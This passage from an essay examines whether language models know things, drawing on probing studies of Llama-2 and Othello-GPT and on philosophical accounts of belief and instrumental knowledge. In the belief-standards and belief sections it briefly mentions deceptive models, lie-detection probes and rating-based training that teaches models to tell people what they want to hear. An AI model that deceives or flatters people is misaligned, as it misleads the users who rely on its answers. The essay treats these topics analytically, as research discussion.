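| Oslo | (5, 1) | 60 | 60 |
| Nairobi | (0, 3.2) | −1 | −1 |
| Paris (kept out of the fitting) | (4, 1.2) | 49 | 49 |

Only the Paris row tests the probe. The first three rows were used to fit it, and a probe with two weights and a constant can fit almost any three places exactly, even if the activations are random. A probe with 8,192 weights could fit thousands of places in the same way, so we learn very little from its accuracy on the places used to fit it.

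Gurnee and Tegmark measured accuracy on the other places with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, $\bar{y}$. The largest model scored 0.91 and the smallest 0.88. A score of 0.91 means that the typical error is about 30% of the typical distance from the average. If the latitudes had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that would be an error of 6 degrees, or roughly the distance from Paris to Marseille. So the map is recognisable but coarse. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the largest model scored only 0.36.

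Latitude and longitude are the researchers' choice of coordinates, and they may not be the model's. Longitude is a particularly awkward choice. Fiji is at about 178° E and Samoa at about 172° W, so their longitudes differ by 350 although the islands are neighbours. On the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, fits probes to positions on a globe instead. With latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$, these are

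$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\ \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\ \sin\varphi)$$

Up to about 45 degrees, $\sin\varphi$ grows nearly in proportion to $\varphi$, so a linear probe that can recover one can roughly recover the other. A probe's success with either set of coordinates doesn't show which one the model uses, if it uses either.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Anyone with an atlas can get Cairo's location from the word "Cairo" on a luggage tag. The model computes its activation from the same word, so the activation can't carry more information about the location than the word does. In terms of mutual information,

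$$I(\text{location}; \text{activation}) \le I(\text{location}; \text{name})$$

The network can only put the information into a form that is easier to read. A probe measures how easy it is to read, but the result depends on how much computation the probe does itself. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes an extreme case in which a probe for the state of a board game could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules while being trained, and work out the board without any help from the model.

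A linear probe can't do anything so elaborate, but it can still supply geography that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that Llama-2 might only have a separate feature for each country, which is on for places in that country and off for the rest. A probe could then predict

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c [\text{place is in country } c] \times (\text{average latitude of } c)$$

This would give a decent map of the world. But all the latitudes would be in the probe's weights, and the model itself would represent only which country each place is in.

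To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one whole country left out. A probe that relied only on country features would have no useful weight for the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. The share was 7% with the country included and 16% with it left out, compared with 50% for random predictions. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that it doesn't rule out features for regions that cross borders. If Llama-2 had a feature for the Iberian peninsula, a probe fitted on Spain would put Lisbon in about the right place even if the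 model had nothing like a coordinate.

Other controls make it less likely that the map comes from the probe rather than the model. A small neural network used as a probe scored 0.93, hardly better than the linear probe. Probes with a hundredth or a thousandth as many weights still recovered much of the map. As the number of weights increased, the probes got the order of places right before they got the coordinates right. Probes fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, located places of that type nearly as well as probes fitted with them.

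All these controls test what information the activations contain and in what form. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* showed that a network can hold information it doesn't use. We have to change the activations to find out whether the network uses this information.

### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as F5, D6, C3, and did not include the board or the rules.

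After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, which shows that the model hadn't simply memorised games.

The legal moves depend on where the discs are, so Li and colleagues fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, but a small neural network used as a probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of network got 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the low error rate depended on something the model acquired in training.

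They then ran an intervention. Suppose that the probe decodes a board $B$ with a white disc on E6, and let $B'$ be the same board with a black disc there. Let $L$ measure how badly the probe's output for an activation $x$ matches $B'$. The researchers changed the activation in small steps that reduce $L$:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Once the probe's output was $B'$, the researchers let the network continue. Changing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use information from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer turned the disc back to its original colour. So they repeated the change in each later layer.

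Finally, they compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on $B'$, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the unedited model averaged 2.68 errors and the edited model averaged 0.12. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, so the edit can't have worked by triggering a memorized game.

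This is much better evidence of use than a change in behaviour alone. Damaging a network nearly always changes what it does, but damage wouldn't make it predict the legal moves for a particular board other than the real one. The probe guided the edit, but the researchers judged the result independently of the probe, by the model's moves.

Later work complicated the original finding that linear probes could not read the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that they can if they classify discs as the mover's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong categories, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language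 models on Othello and used an unsupervised method, which needs no labelled examples, to match the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This result makes it harder to argue that the information about the board comes from the probe rather than the model.

### Changing the location of Cairo

Gurnee and Tegmark's interventions on Llama-2 were more limited. They looked for single neurons, units that each compute one number, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. They set one of these "space neurons" to zero in the smallest model and searched for the texts where its predictions worsened most. After "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value. When they set another space neuron to zero, predictions worsened most in sentences about climate. These neurons affect some predictions about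 places, but the researchers chose these examples because the effects were largest, and setting a neuron to zero doesn't show that the model was using its number as a coordinate.

They came closer with dates. Given a prompt saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19", they held one "time neuron" at various values, and the model's prediction of the decade changed. They report no experiment of this kind for places, where one could try to move Cairo to the latitude of Oslo. The smallest edit that makes the probe report a new latitude $y'$ is

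$$h' = h + \frac{y' - \hat{y}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the invented example, $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 125$, so moving the probe's reading for Cairo from 30 to 60 means changing Cairo's activation from (2, 1) to (4.4, −0.2). This still differs from Oslo's activation, (5, 1), so the rest of the network may not treat the edited Cairo as a northern city.

To find out, we would ask the edited model whether Cairo is north of Rome and how long Cairo's days are in June. Those answers should change, while its answers about Cairo's language and river should stay the same. If the answer about language changes to Norwegian, the edit has changed the country as well as the latitude. Edits of equal size in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. If no answer changed, the model might still be using another copy of the location, as the later layers of Othello-GPT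 could use another copy of the board.

### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that the loose machine-learning sense of "representation" is too weak for the explanations researchers want. Suppose a model marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That explains the mistake only if something in the network stands for parts of speech and was wrong about "waltzes". Harding proposes three conditions for representation, which closely match the definition used so far: the activations carry information about a property of the input (*Information*), the system uses that information to perform its task (*Use*), and an activation could be wrong about the property (*Misrepresentation*).

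She presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. Yetman rejects the condition about misrepresentation and also argues that a general account shouldn't depend on a choice of task. The dependence is useful for testing a model, though, because Llama-2 might use a location when naming the right continent but not when comparing two distances.

Othello-GPT meets all three conditions. Its activations carry information about the board and affect which moves it predicts. When Li and colleagues edited an activation, it misrepresented the actual game and led to the wrong moves. It's less clear that meeting the conditions is enough for knowledge. The model uses the information about the board for only one task, predicting legal moves, much as the governor uses its temperature only to slow the processor. Harding also says explicitly that her conditions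 concern components of a system, and a component could represent the board without the whole system knowing anything.

The coordinates in Llama-2 meet the first condition. The evidence that the model uses them is suggestive but incomplete. This makes misrepresentation hard to test, because without a link to behaviour we can't tell whether an error is in the model or in the probe's reading of it. Suppose a text is about Paris, Texas, and the probe decodes the location of Paris, France. If the model then predicts a boat trip on the Seine, it's reasonable to say that the activation misrepresented the town. If it predicts a drive to Dallas, the error was probably in the probe.

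### Four standards for belief

Knowledge ordinarily requires belief, and representing something isn't enough to count as believing it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success and false ones wouldn't. Coherence requires them to be nearly consistent, to stay the same when sentences are rephrased, and to extend to sentences built from others with "and" and "not". Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and people. Use requires the model to rely on the decoded state in the way one relies on a belief.

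No standard is enough on its own. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had built to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true. On common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When the test also included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%. The probes were presumably detecting a property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but isn't truth.

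Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false. Llama-2's coordinates don't mark sentences, so to apply the standards to them, we have to treat a latitude of 30 as if it were the belief that Cairo is at 30° N.

| Standard | Evidence from Llama-2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $R^2$ of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.36 within New York City | Met for well-known places |
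| Coherence | Asking for the location in the prompt makes little difference, but random words before the name lower accuracy; no tests of negation or combined claims | Mostly untested |
| Uniformity | One probe works for cities, landmarks and buildings, but it reads only locations | Met within geography, not beyond it |
| Use | Removing a space neuron harms some predictions; no one location put in place of another | Partly tested |

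The coordinates can look more coherent than they are. If the probe puts Oslo north of Paris and Paris north of Cairo, it must also put Oslo north of Cairo, because it represents their latitudes as numbers (60, 49 and 30) and any three numbers can be ordered this way. It is more important to know whether the model's own predictions about the three cities are consistent with each other, and a probe on the names can't show that.

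It is also harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of a board. The rules of Othello fix the legal moves once we know where the discs are, but how someone acts on a belief about Cairo depends on her other beliefs and desires. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a deceptive model would need true beliefs as much as an honest one. They suggest testing beliefs through the advice a model gives. If we edit a model so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain.

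### Orbits without forces

The Othello model predicts moves well and represents the board internally, but a model can predict outcomes well without representing what determines them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) gives an example from astronomy.

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force:

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

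Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. Kepler's description is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law also applies to the tides and to a falling apple.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits until it predicted them very accurately. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on the planet. A network that already organised its information around forces should generalise from a few examples, but this one didn't. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, to the network's outputs and got a nonsensical law of force. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, the forces failed to appear even with 20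 billion tokens of training data, and the reason was unclear.

The result shows that a network can predict one quantity well without having the quantity that explains it. The network may still have had information about where the planets were. The method comes closer than an ordinary probe to testing flexible use, because it tests whether the network can apply its information to a new task. Failing the test is not conclusive, since a network might have the right information and still not use it after a little extra training.

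We could test Llama-2's locations in a similar way. The length of the day on 21 June depends almost entirely on latitude. We could train the model on the figures for fifty cities in Europe and Asia, then ask about cities in Chile. A model that can use latitude should do well, but one with only a feature for each country would have no basis for its answers. An invented quantity with the same dependence on latitude would be better, since the training text may already include day lengths.

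### Decoded beliefs and recommendations

The best recent comparison of what a probe can read from a model with what the model uses is in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026). In each of five rounds, a user chooses one of three flights. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the user gives each of these a hidden weight. An ideal assistant starts with a probability for every combination of weights, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each choice, and uses them to recommend a flight.

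The study compares two copies of Gemma-2, a language model from Google. Other researchers had trained one copy to imitate the ideal assistant and the other to predict what the user chose. The first copy made the same recommendation as the ideal assistant 84% of the time, and the second did so 69% of the time. Random guessing would match it 33% of the time.

Linear probes could decode the ideal assistant's probabilities from the middle layers of both copies, though more accurately from the first. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not find that recommendations were better where the decoded beliefs were closer to the ideal, as one might expect if the copies were acting on those beliefs. How well a probe could decode the final choice was associated with the probabilities the models gave to the three flights, which is less surprising.

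They then wrote a particular belief about the user into the activations, which partly changed the first copy's recommendations, although no single layer or token was responsible. The second copy's activations held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When they transplanted the first copy's beliefs into the second, its recommendations improved, but not to the level of the first. So the second copy had worse beliefs and also used them less well. A probe alone would have detected the user's preferences in both copies but not the difference in how well the copies used them.

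### "The model knows"

Azaria and Mitchell called their paper on detecting truth *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Their evidence for "knows" was a probe's accuracy. Researchers who use the word this way mean roughly that a model knows a quantity if some probe of a given type can recover it from the activations, for new inputs, with a given accuracy.

This is a technical attribution, and its truth depends on the type of probe and the accuracy required. Othello-GPT knows the board if the standard is a probe that is a small neural network, but not if it is a linear probe for black and white. Even the untrained copy might count as knowing the board under a lenient standard, since a probe on its activations gets 74% of the squares right, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty".

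Such a definition is fine if readers keep it in mind, but the ordinary meaning of "know" is hard to shut out. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that experts who describe AI in mental terms can assume the understanding that is in dispute. Someone who reads that Llama-2 knows where Cairo is will expect it to notice that nobody can drive from Cairo to Oslo in an afternoon, but a probe on the name "Cairo" gives no reason to expect that.

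Llama-2's activations track the locations of places, and there is some evidence that the model uses them. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test whether it can use a location for a new purpose or correct a wrong one. So "Llama-2 knows where Cairo is" is true in the technical sense, but we can't tell from their evidence whether it is also literally true. To find out, we would also need to look at what the model does when someone asks it about Cairo.

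## A chatbot that says where a garden is

Koraku-en is a landscape garden in Okayama, in western Japan. Suppose someone asks a chatbot where the garden is, and it answers "Okayama". L.A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, discussed this example in the Journal of Neuroscience in January 2026. She concluded that a language model can know a fact like this, but in an engineered sense that differs from how people know it.

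A woman who has visited the garden has what Paul calls worldly knowledge. She understands "Koraku-en is in Okayama" using a model of the world that places the garden beside a river and across the water from a castle. The chatbot has at most instrumental knowledge, which Paul says requires that the system's answer is true, that the system has a matching instrumental belief, and that it produced the answer reliably. Paul starts from Stalnaker's action-guiding definition of knowledge, so an instrumental belief is roughly a state that supplies information for the system's tasks, and the system can have one without feeling sure of anything.

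The reliability condition excludes lucky answers. Tokyo's Koishikawa Korakuen is easy to confuse with the garden in Okayama. If a chatbot answered "Okayama" to eleven wordings of a question about the Okayama garden and "Tokyo" to nine others, the eleven answers would be true, but only because of how the question happened to be worded.

According to Paul, a thermostat knows the temperature only metaphorically. A working thermostat is accurate and reliable, so it can fail only her belief condition. Her distinction between the thermostat and the chatbot therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as an instrumental belief.

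### Task structure and world models

Paul first drew the distinction with the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, which a journal published in 2024, define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of things and processes in the world, including what causes what. Let $W$ be the relation "west of" between places, and let $f$ assign an internal state to each place. The internal states preserve this relation if there is some relation $W'$ between them such that

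$$W(a,b) \rightarrow W'(f(a), f(b))$$

Hiroshima is west of Okayama, and Okayama is west of Osaka. Someone whose mental map preserves these relations can work out that a westbound train from Osaka reaches Okayama before Hiroshima, even if nobody has told her.

A language model might answer many questions without anything like this. Text on the internet contains many tasks, such as summaries that follow "TL;DR" and sentences paired with their translations. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the task from the preceding text. Yildirim and Paul suggest that this ability is the source of instrumental knowledge. They think machine translation may need very little else, since a program can learn which phrases correspond in two languages without representing what the phrases are about.

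Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the wrong answer eight times out of ten, although anyone who imagines the objects will see that the two questions are the same. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 was instead comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works best for common phrases. A newer model that answers both questions correctly might have a model of forces, or its training text might have contained more about spheres and cubes, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which kind of knowledge produced it.

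Yildirim and Paul allow that a model could have both kinds of knowledge. A network has far too few parameters to memorise its training text, so it has to compress the text, and representing the world that people were writing about would be an efficient way to do that. But there are many ways to compress a text, and they admit that crediting a language model with a world model takes "a leap of faith". They expect training to produce only as much of a world model as common tasks justify, because detailed models take a lot of computation to run. People also leave out detail they don't need, such as the exact path of a spilled drink when they only need to know whether it will run left or right. Likewise, a model could answer most questions about Koraku-en without representing where its ponds and tea houses are.

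### Maps, abacuses and traffic lights

In *LLMs don't know anything*, the philosophers Goddu, Noë and Thompson object to the whole project. They argue that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. A map doesn't know the way home and has no home to go to, and an abacus has no debts to calculate. The people who make and use these tools have the knowledge. They argue that a chatbot, too, performs only our tasks and none of its own, and that its answers are true and relevant only by our standards.

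Being a tool doesn't by itself prevent something from knowing. People breed and train guide dogs for their own purposes, yet a guide dog may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would presumably answer that the dog also has purposes of its own, so their case depends more on agency than on the comparison with maps. The comparison also leaves out a difference in flexibility. A map's lines stay the same wherever we want to go, and we have to find the route ourselves, whereas a chatbot can propose a route to Koraku-en for someone who hates trains and has a dog with her.

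They also deny that a model of something can become the thing it models. That is true of storms, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, but a program that simulates an adding machine produces real sums. The two sides disagree about whether knowing is more like a storm or more like adding, so the general principle doesn't settle the question.

Goddu and colleagues make a stronger argument about causes. Someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or that drawing the curtains would end it. They argue that no amount of prediction can provide the idea of *making* something happen, which people acquire by acting and by watching others act. They add that psychologists already use "instrumental knowledge" in almost the opposite sense from Yildirim and Paul,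 for what an animal learns when its action produces a result, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

This argument supports less than their title claims. To know that a garden is in Okayama, a person needn't understand what causes what, beyond perhaps a very basic grasp of what it is for a thing to be somewhere. Text also differs from lights on a wall because it includes reports of what happened when people intervened. A reader who has never touched a fuse can learn from a manual that pulling a certain one will stop the traffic light. Goddu and colleagues could reply that she understands the manual because she has acted on other things. Their argument applies less well to models trained by trial and error. When developers reward a model for using a tool successfully, its outputs have consequences and the training strengthens the outputs that led to success, which is more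 like the rat's training than like watching lights.

Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal that there are new ways of characterising and acquiring knowledge. This is a fair answer to the complaint about terminology, since anyone may define a term as long as readers can tell which sense is meant. It also fits their original paper, which said that we are in a conceptual revolution about knowledge. But a new definition doesn't answer the point about agency, because if language models have a new kind of knowledge, we still have to say what has it.

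### Who uses the instrument?

A nurse uses a thermometer as an instrument to find out a patient's temperature. She is separate from the thermometer, and if it breaks she can still feel the patient's forehead. In the chatbot's case, the instrument is next-word prediction. The person who asks about Koraku-en uses it, but if she is the only user, the knowledge is hers, as Goddu and colleagues say. The network doesn't seem to be a second user, because all it does is predict the next word.

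The network's output might guide actions when the network is part of a larger system. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the objective that developers use to train a model from the behaviour of the products they build with it. A product adds instructions, a rule for picking tokens, stored notes and tools such as a search engine. Suppose a travel assistant is planning a day at Koraku-en. The network outputs a request for trains to Okayama, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the network's next input. The network then outputs a request to book the 9:15 train. In this loop "Okayama" guides actions, although the network still produces each output by predicting tokens.

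This gives Paul's account a user, but only in a weak sense. If we remove the network from the travel assistant, the remaining programs can't find out anything about gardens, so the user isn't independent of the predictor in the way a nurse is independent of a thermometer. Lin also warns against treating competence at a task as evidence of agency.

However, knowing probably doesn't require an independent user. A woman uses her memory to find her way home, and no second person inside her consults it. If a separate user were always required, that user would need a mechanism too, and then a further user. It is more sensible to say that a whole system uses one of its parts when the part's information contributes to many things the system does. "Instrumental" then doesn't imply a separate user, and the test for the travel assistant is how many of its decisions would change if the garden were somewhere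 else.

### Evidence of a world model

Paul assumes that language models lack world models and so have at most instrumental knowledge. Evidence against a blanket version of this assumption already existed in 2023. Yildirim and Paul discussed Othello-GPT, whose predicted moves changed appropriately when researchers edited the representation of the board in its activations. They also described Patel and Pavlick's finding that language models shown a few labelled examples of one hue, such as red, did better than chance at naming colours from the rest of the spectrum. This suggests that the models had learned something about how colours relate to one another.

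Yildirim and Paul gave reasons for caution. Othello is a tiny domain in which every square has its own token, and the training games covered it densely. Nobody knows whether even the largest collections of text cover ordinary physics as thoroughly. In another study of colour, Abdou and colleagues found that the similarities between a model's states for different colours correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with the similarities that people perceive, even though colour has a simple three-dimensional structure and people write about it constantly.

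Later work makes the assumption harder to maintain. The decoded coordinates of places suggest that language models contain at least a rough map. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* reports a Brown University study presented at a machine-learning conference in April 2026. The study found evidence that language models encode real-world causal constraints in a way that predicts human judgments. Such constraints concern what can happen, which is part of what Yildirim and Paul meant by a world model. But a state that predicts people's judgments about events may fall far short of a model that can work out what would happen next. Language models also still tend to solve one version of a causal problem and fail another with the same structure, as GPT-4 did with the sphere and the cube.

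So current models probably have partial world models that are better for some subjects than for others. Paul's two kinds of knowledge are then the ends of a scale, as she and Yildirim originally allowed. The claim that the chatbot has instrumental knowledge also doesn't depend on her assumption, because a system that used a world model could meet all three conditions too.

We can test how much of a world model lies behind "Okayama". The earth turns one degree every four minutes, and Okayama is at about 133.9° E and Tokyo at about 139.7° E, so the sun rises later over the garden by roughly

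$$(139.7 - 133.9) \times 4 \approx 23 \text{ minutes}$$

A chatbot's training data may include the sunrise times for both cities, but it is less likely to include what would happen if Koraku-en were moved to Sapporo, far to the north-east. A model that uses locations should answer that the sun would rise earlier, that midsummer days would be longer, and that the cherry trees would flower weeks later. A model that had only learned to continue "Koraku-en is in" with "Okayama" would have no basis for these answers.

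The chatbot may still differ from the visitor, who could walk from the castle to the garden gate with her phone switched off. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in his book *Concepts at the Interface* that human thought gets much of its power from combining general reasoning with specialised abilities such as perception and movement. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, a reply to commentators, he maintains that current chatbots don't think in this hybrid way, though he grants that pictures or video can supplement them and that a chatbot connected to a robot's controller might count as using sensorimotor knowledge. The chatbot and the visitor do think about places differently, but knowing where a place is doesn't clearly require the visitor's way of thinking, since most people who know that Machu Picchu is in Peru couldn't walk there.

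### The ant, the worm and the wasp

Paul also has to say where knowledge begins among simpler systems. She credits the worm *C. elegans* and the desert ant with knowledge, but not the *Sphex* wasp or the thermostat. All four respond reliably to their surroundings, so the distinction has to depend on how they use what they register.

The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. If it grows up with plenty of food at 20 °C and someone then puts it on a plate that is cooler at one end, it crawls to the 20 °C part and stays near it. A worm raised at 15 °C looks for 15 °C instead. If the worm goes hungry at its usual temperature, it stops seeking that temperature. A thermostat keeps its set point until someone turns the dial, but the worm has a modest flexibility, because its preference depends on what it has learned about temperature and food together.

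The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders in loops over bare ground in search of food and then runs home in a nearly straight line. If it walks distances $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in compass directions $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, the way home is

$$\vec{h} = -\sum_i s_i\,(\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i)$$

The ant gets the directions from the sky. In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf showed that it gets the distances from its strides. They trained ants to walk ten metres along a channel from the nest to some food. At the food, they glued stilts made of pig bristles to the legs of some ants and shortened the legs of others. They then put the ants in a second channel with no nest in it and recorded where each one stopped running and began to search.

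| Legs on the way out | Legs on the way home | Where the ants searched |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | about 10 metres |
| normal | stilts | about 15 metres |
| normal | shortened | about 6 metres |
| stilts | stilts | about 10 metres |
| shortened | shortened | about 10 metres |

Ants that walked out on normal legs and went home on stilts took roughly the right number of strides, but each stride carried them too far. When they made the whole trip on stilts, the error disappeared. So something in the ant tracks the distance to the nest, guides its run, and can be wrong in predictable ways. This intervention provides excellent evidence of representation. It doesn't show much flexibility, though, because the ants on stilts had no way to notice that their strides had changed, and they used the distance for only one purpose. Other behavior, such as learning the landmarks around the entrance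 and using them together with a sense of distance and direction, is better evidence that an ant knows where its nest is.

The story of the *Sphex* wasp is the standard example of behaviour that merely looks intelligent. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre did this in the nineteenth century and reported that one wasp repeated the routine about forty times. Dennett was among the philosophers who made the story famous.

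The philosopher Fred Keijzer argued in 2013 that this story has survived because it offers a neat contrast with human thought. Fabre tried the same trick on wasps from another colony, and after two or three rounds they dragged the cricket straight in without inspecting the burrow. Later authors mostly left that out. If some *Sphex* wasps can break the routine, *Sphex* wasps shouldn't be grouped with thermostats.

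Even if every wasp behaved like Fabre's first one, Paul's line would be in the wrong place. In the 1930s the biologist Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pine cones around the burrow of another kind of digging wasp. When he moved the ring while the wasp was away, it came back to the middle of the cones. A wasp could therefore follow a rigid routine with crickets and still use learned information to find its burrow. Ants also have rigid routines. Harvester ants will carry a living, struggling nestmate to the refuse heap if someone has dabbed it with a chemical that dead ants give off. A line between rigid and flexible uses of information is defensible, but it separates states within one animal, so it can't sort whole species. Similarly, a chatbot may know where Koraku-en is and still have only a habit of words for thousands of smaller gardens.

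Piccinini and Hetherington's definition requires slightly more than Paul's. On their view, knowing a fact means knowing how to represent it, ground the representation in the fact, store traces of the representation, and use it to guide action when needed. The ant grounds its representation of the distance home by walking. The chatbot's "Okayama" depends on the fact less directly, through people who visited the garden or looked it up and then wrote about it. Most people outside Japan who know where Koraku-en is learned it the same way, so this indirectness can't disqualify the chatbot. The chatbot less clearly meets the requirement to guide action, unless it is part of something like the travel assistant.

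### Belief without conviction

An instrumental belief may seem too weak to be a belief in the ordinary sense. One could instead argue from knowledge to belief, on the grounds that chatbots obviously know that Paris is the capital of France and that whatever is known is believed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find this argument too simple. Learning from a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot knows anything, since we can also learn about the world from a dictionary, or learn which animals passed from tracks in the snow, without the snow knowing it.

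Hofweber and colleagues propose that a state counts as a belief, rather than mere information, only if being false would make it defective, even when it is useful. Imagining doesn't meet this requirement, because a person who imagines that she is a head chef hasn't made a mistake. Suppose a language model is trained only to predict text, and most of that text wrongly puts Koraku-en in Tokyo. A high probability for "Tokyo" would then be exactly what the model was trained to produce. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, and that giving it a world model wouldn't change this, because a false but simple world model that predicted the text well would serve its purpose.

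Further training may change this. Developers usually have people rate a model's answers and then adjust its parameters to earn higher ratings. If raters reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, the model's internal states can acquire truth as a goal and thereby become beliefs. But raters reward what they think is true, and sometimes what they like. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions, as an initial reason for scepticism, that such training teaches models to tell people what they want to hear. The model may still form beliefs, since schoolteachers also mark some right answers wrong and their pupils still form beliefs. But how fully it meets the standard depends on how the developers ran the training.

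Their view also conflicts with Paul's in one kind of case. Suppose two models give the same answers about Koraku-en in every situation, but one was trained only on text and the other was also rated for truthfulness during training. Paul's conditions concern truth, use and reliability, so either both models should meet them or neither should. Hofweber and colleagues would say that only the second has a belief. People who think a bell's makers determine what its ringing is supposed to mean will accept this, but those who judge knowers by what they can do will think the training history makes no difference.

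Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is more cautious about words like "know" and "believe". He would say that knowing "Okayama" is likely to come after "Koraku-en is in" is different from knowing that the garden is there. He sorts systems into a hierarchy that begins with the bare model, and thinks the word "belief" fits better higher up. A chatbot at least behaves in some way, and he finds it perfectly natural to say that ChatGPT knows a colleague is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote some paper nobody has heard of. Yet he holds that even a chatbot that converses as well as a person doesn't have beliefs in the full sense. He thinks that to have a belief about the world we share, a system must be able to revise it in light of evidence from that world. A chatbot that only exchanges text with its user has very little contact with such evidence. A travel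 assistant has rather more contact with it if it looks up a map, finds that it has confused two gardens and cancels a booking.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a way to describe these systems without first settling what belief is. A system has a *quasi-belief* that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. This is close to Dennett's view, except that Chalmers doesn't claim that believing is nothing more than being interpretable in this way. Paul's instrumental beliefs could be quasi-beliefs, and a true, reliably produced quasi-belief would then be what she calls instrumental knowledge. But on a lenient scheme of interpretation, a thermostat has quasi-beliefs too, so Paul would still need to require flexible use to exclude it.

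With that requirement added, "the chatbot knows where Koraku-en is" can be true in a technical sense, but one correct answer is poor evidence for it. A better test would be to have a user write that she is standing outside the Tokyo Dome, which is next to Koishikawa Korakuen, and wants to walk to Koraku-en before lunch. A system that can use what it has stored about both gardens should ask which one she means, or tell her that one is around the corner and the other is more than three hours away by train. If it also changed its advice when she mentioned having a ticket for the garden beside Okayama Castle, it would be doing most of what we expect from a person who knows where the garden is. Whether it would literally know depends on whether believing requires anything more, such as a concern for truth, as Hofweber and colleagues hold, or contact with the world, as Shanahan holds.

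## A language model that counts characters in a line

A chatbot can learn where a garden is only from what people have written about it, but it usually has to work out the length of a line in the text it is reading, because nobody has written that down. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have traced how one model does this so that it can break lines in the right places. They have also tested whether another model can state the length and use it for other purposes.

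### Why a model has to count

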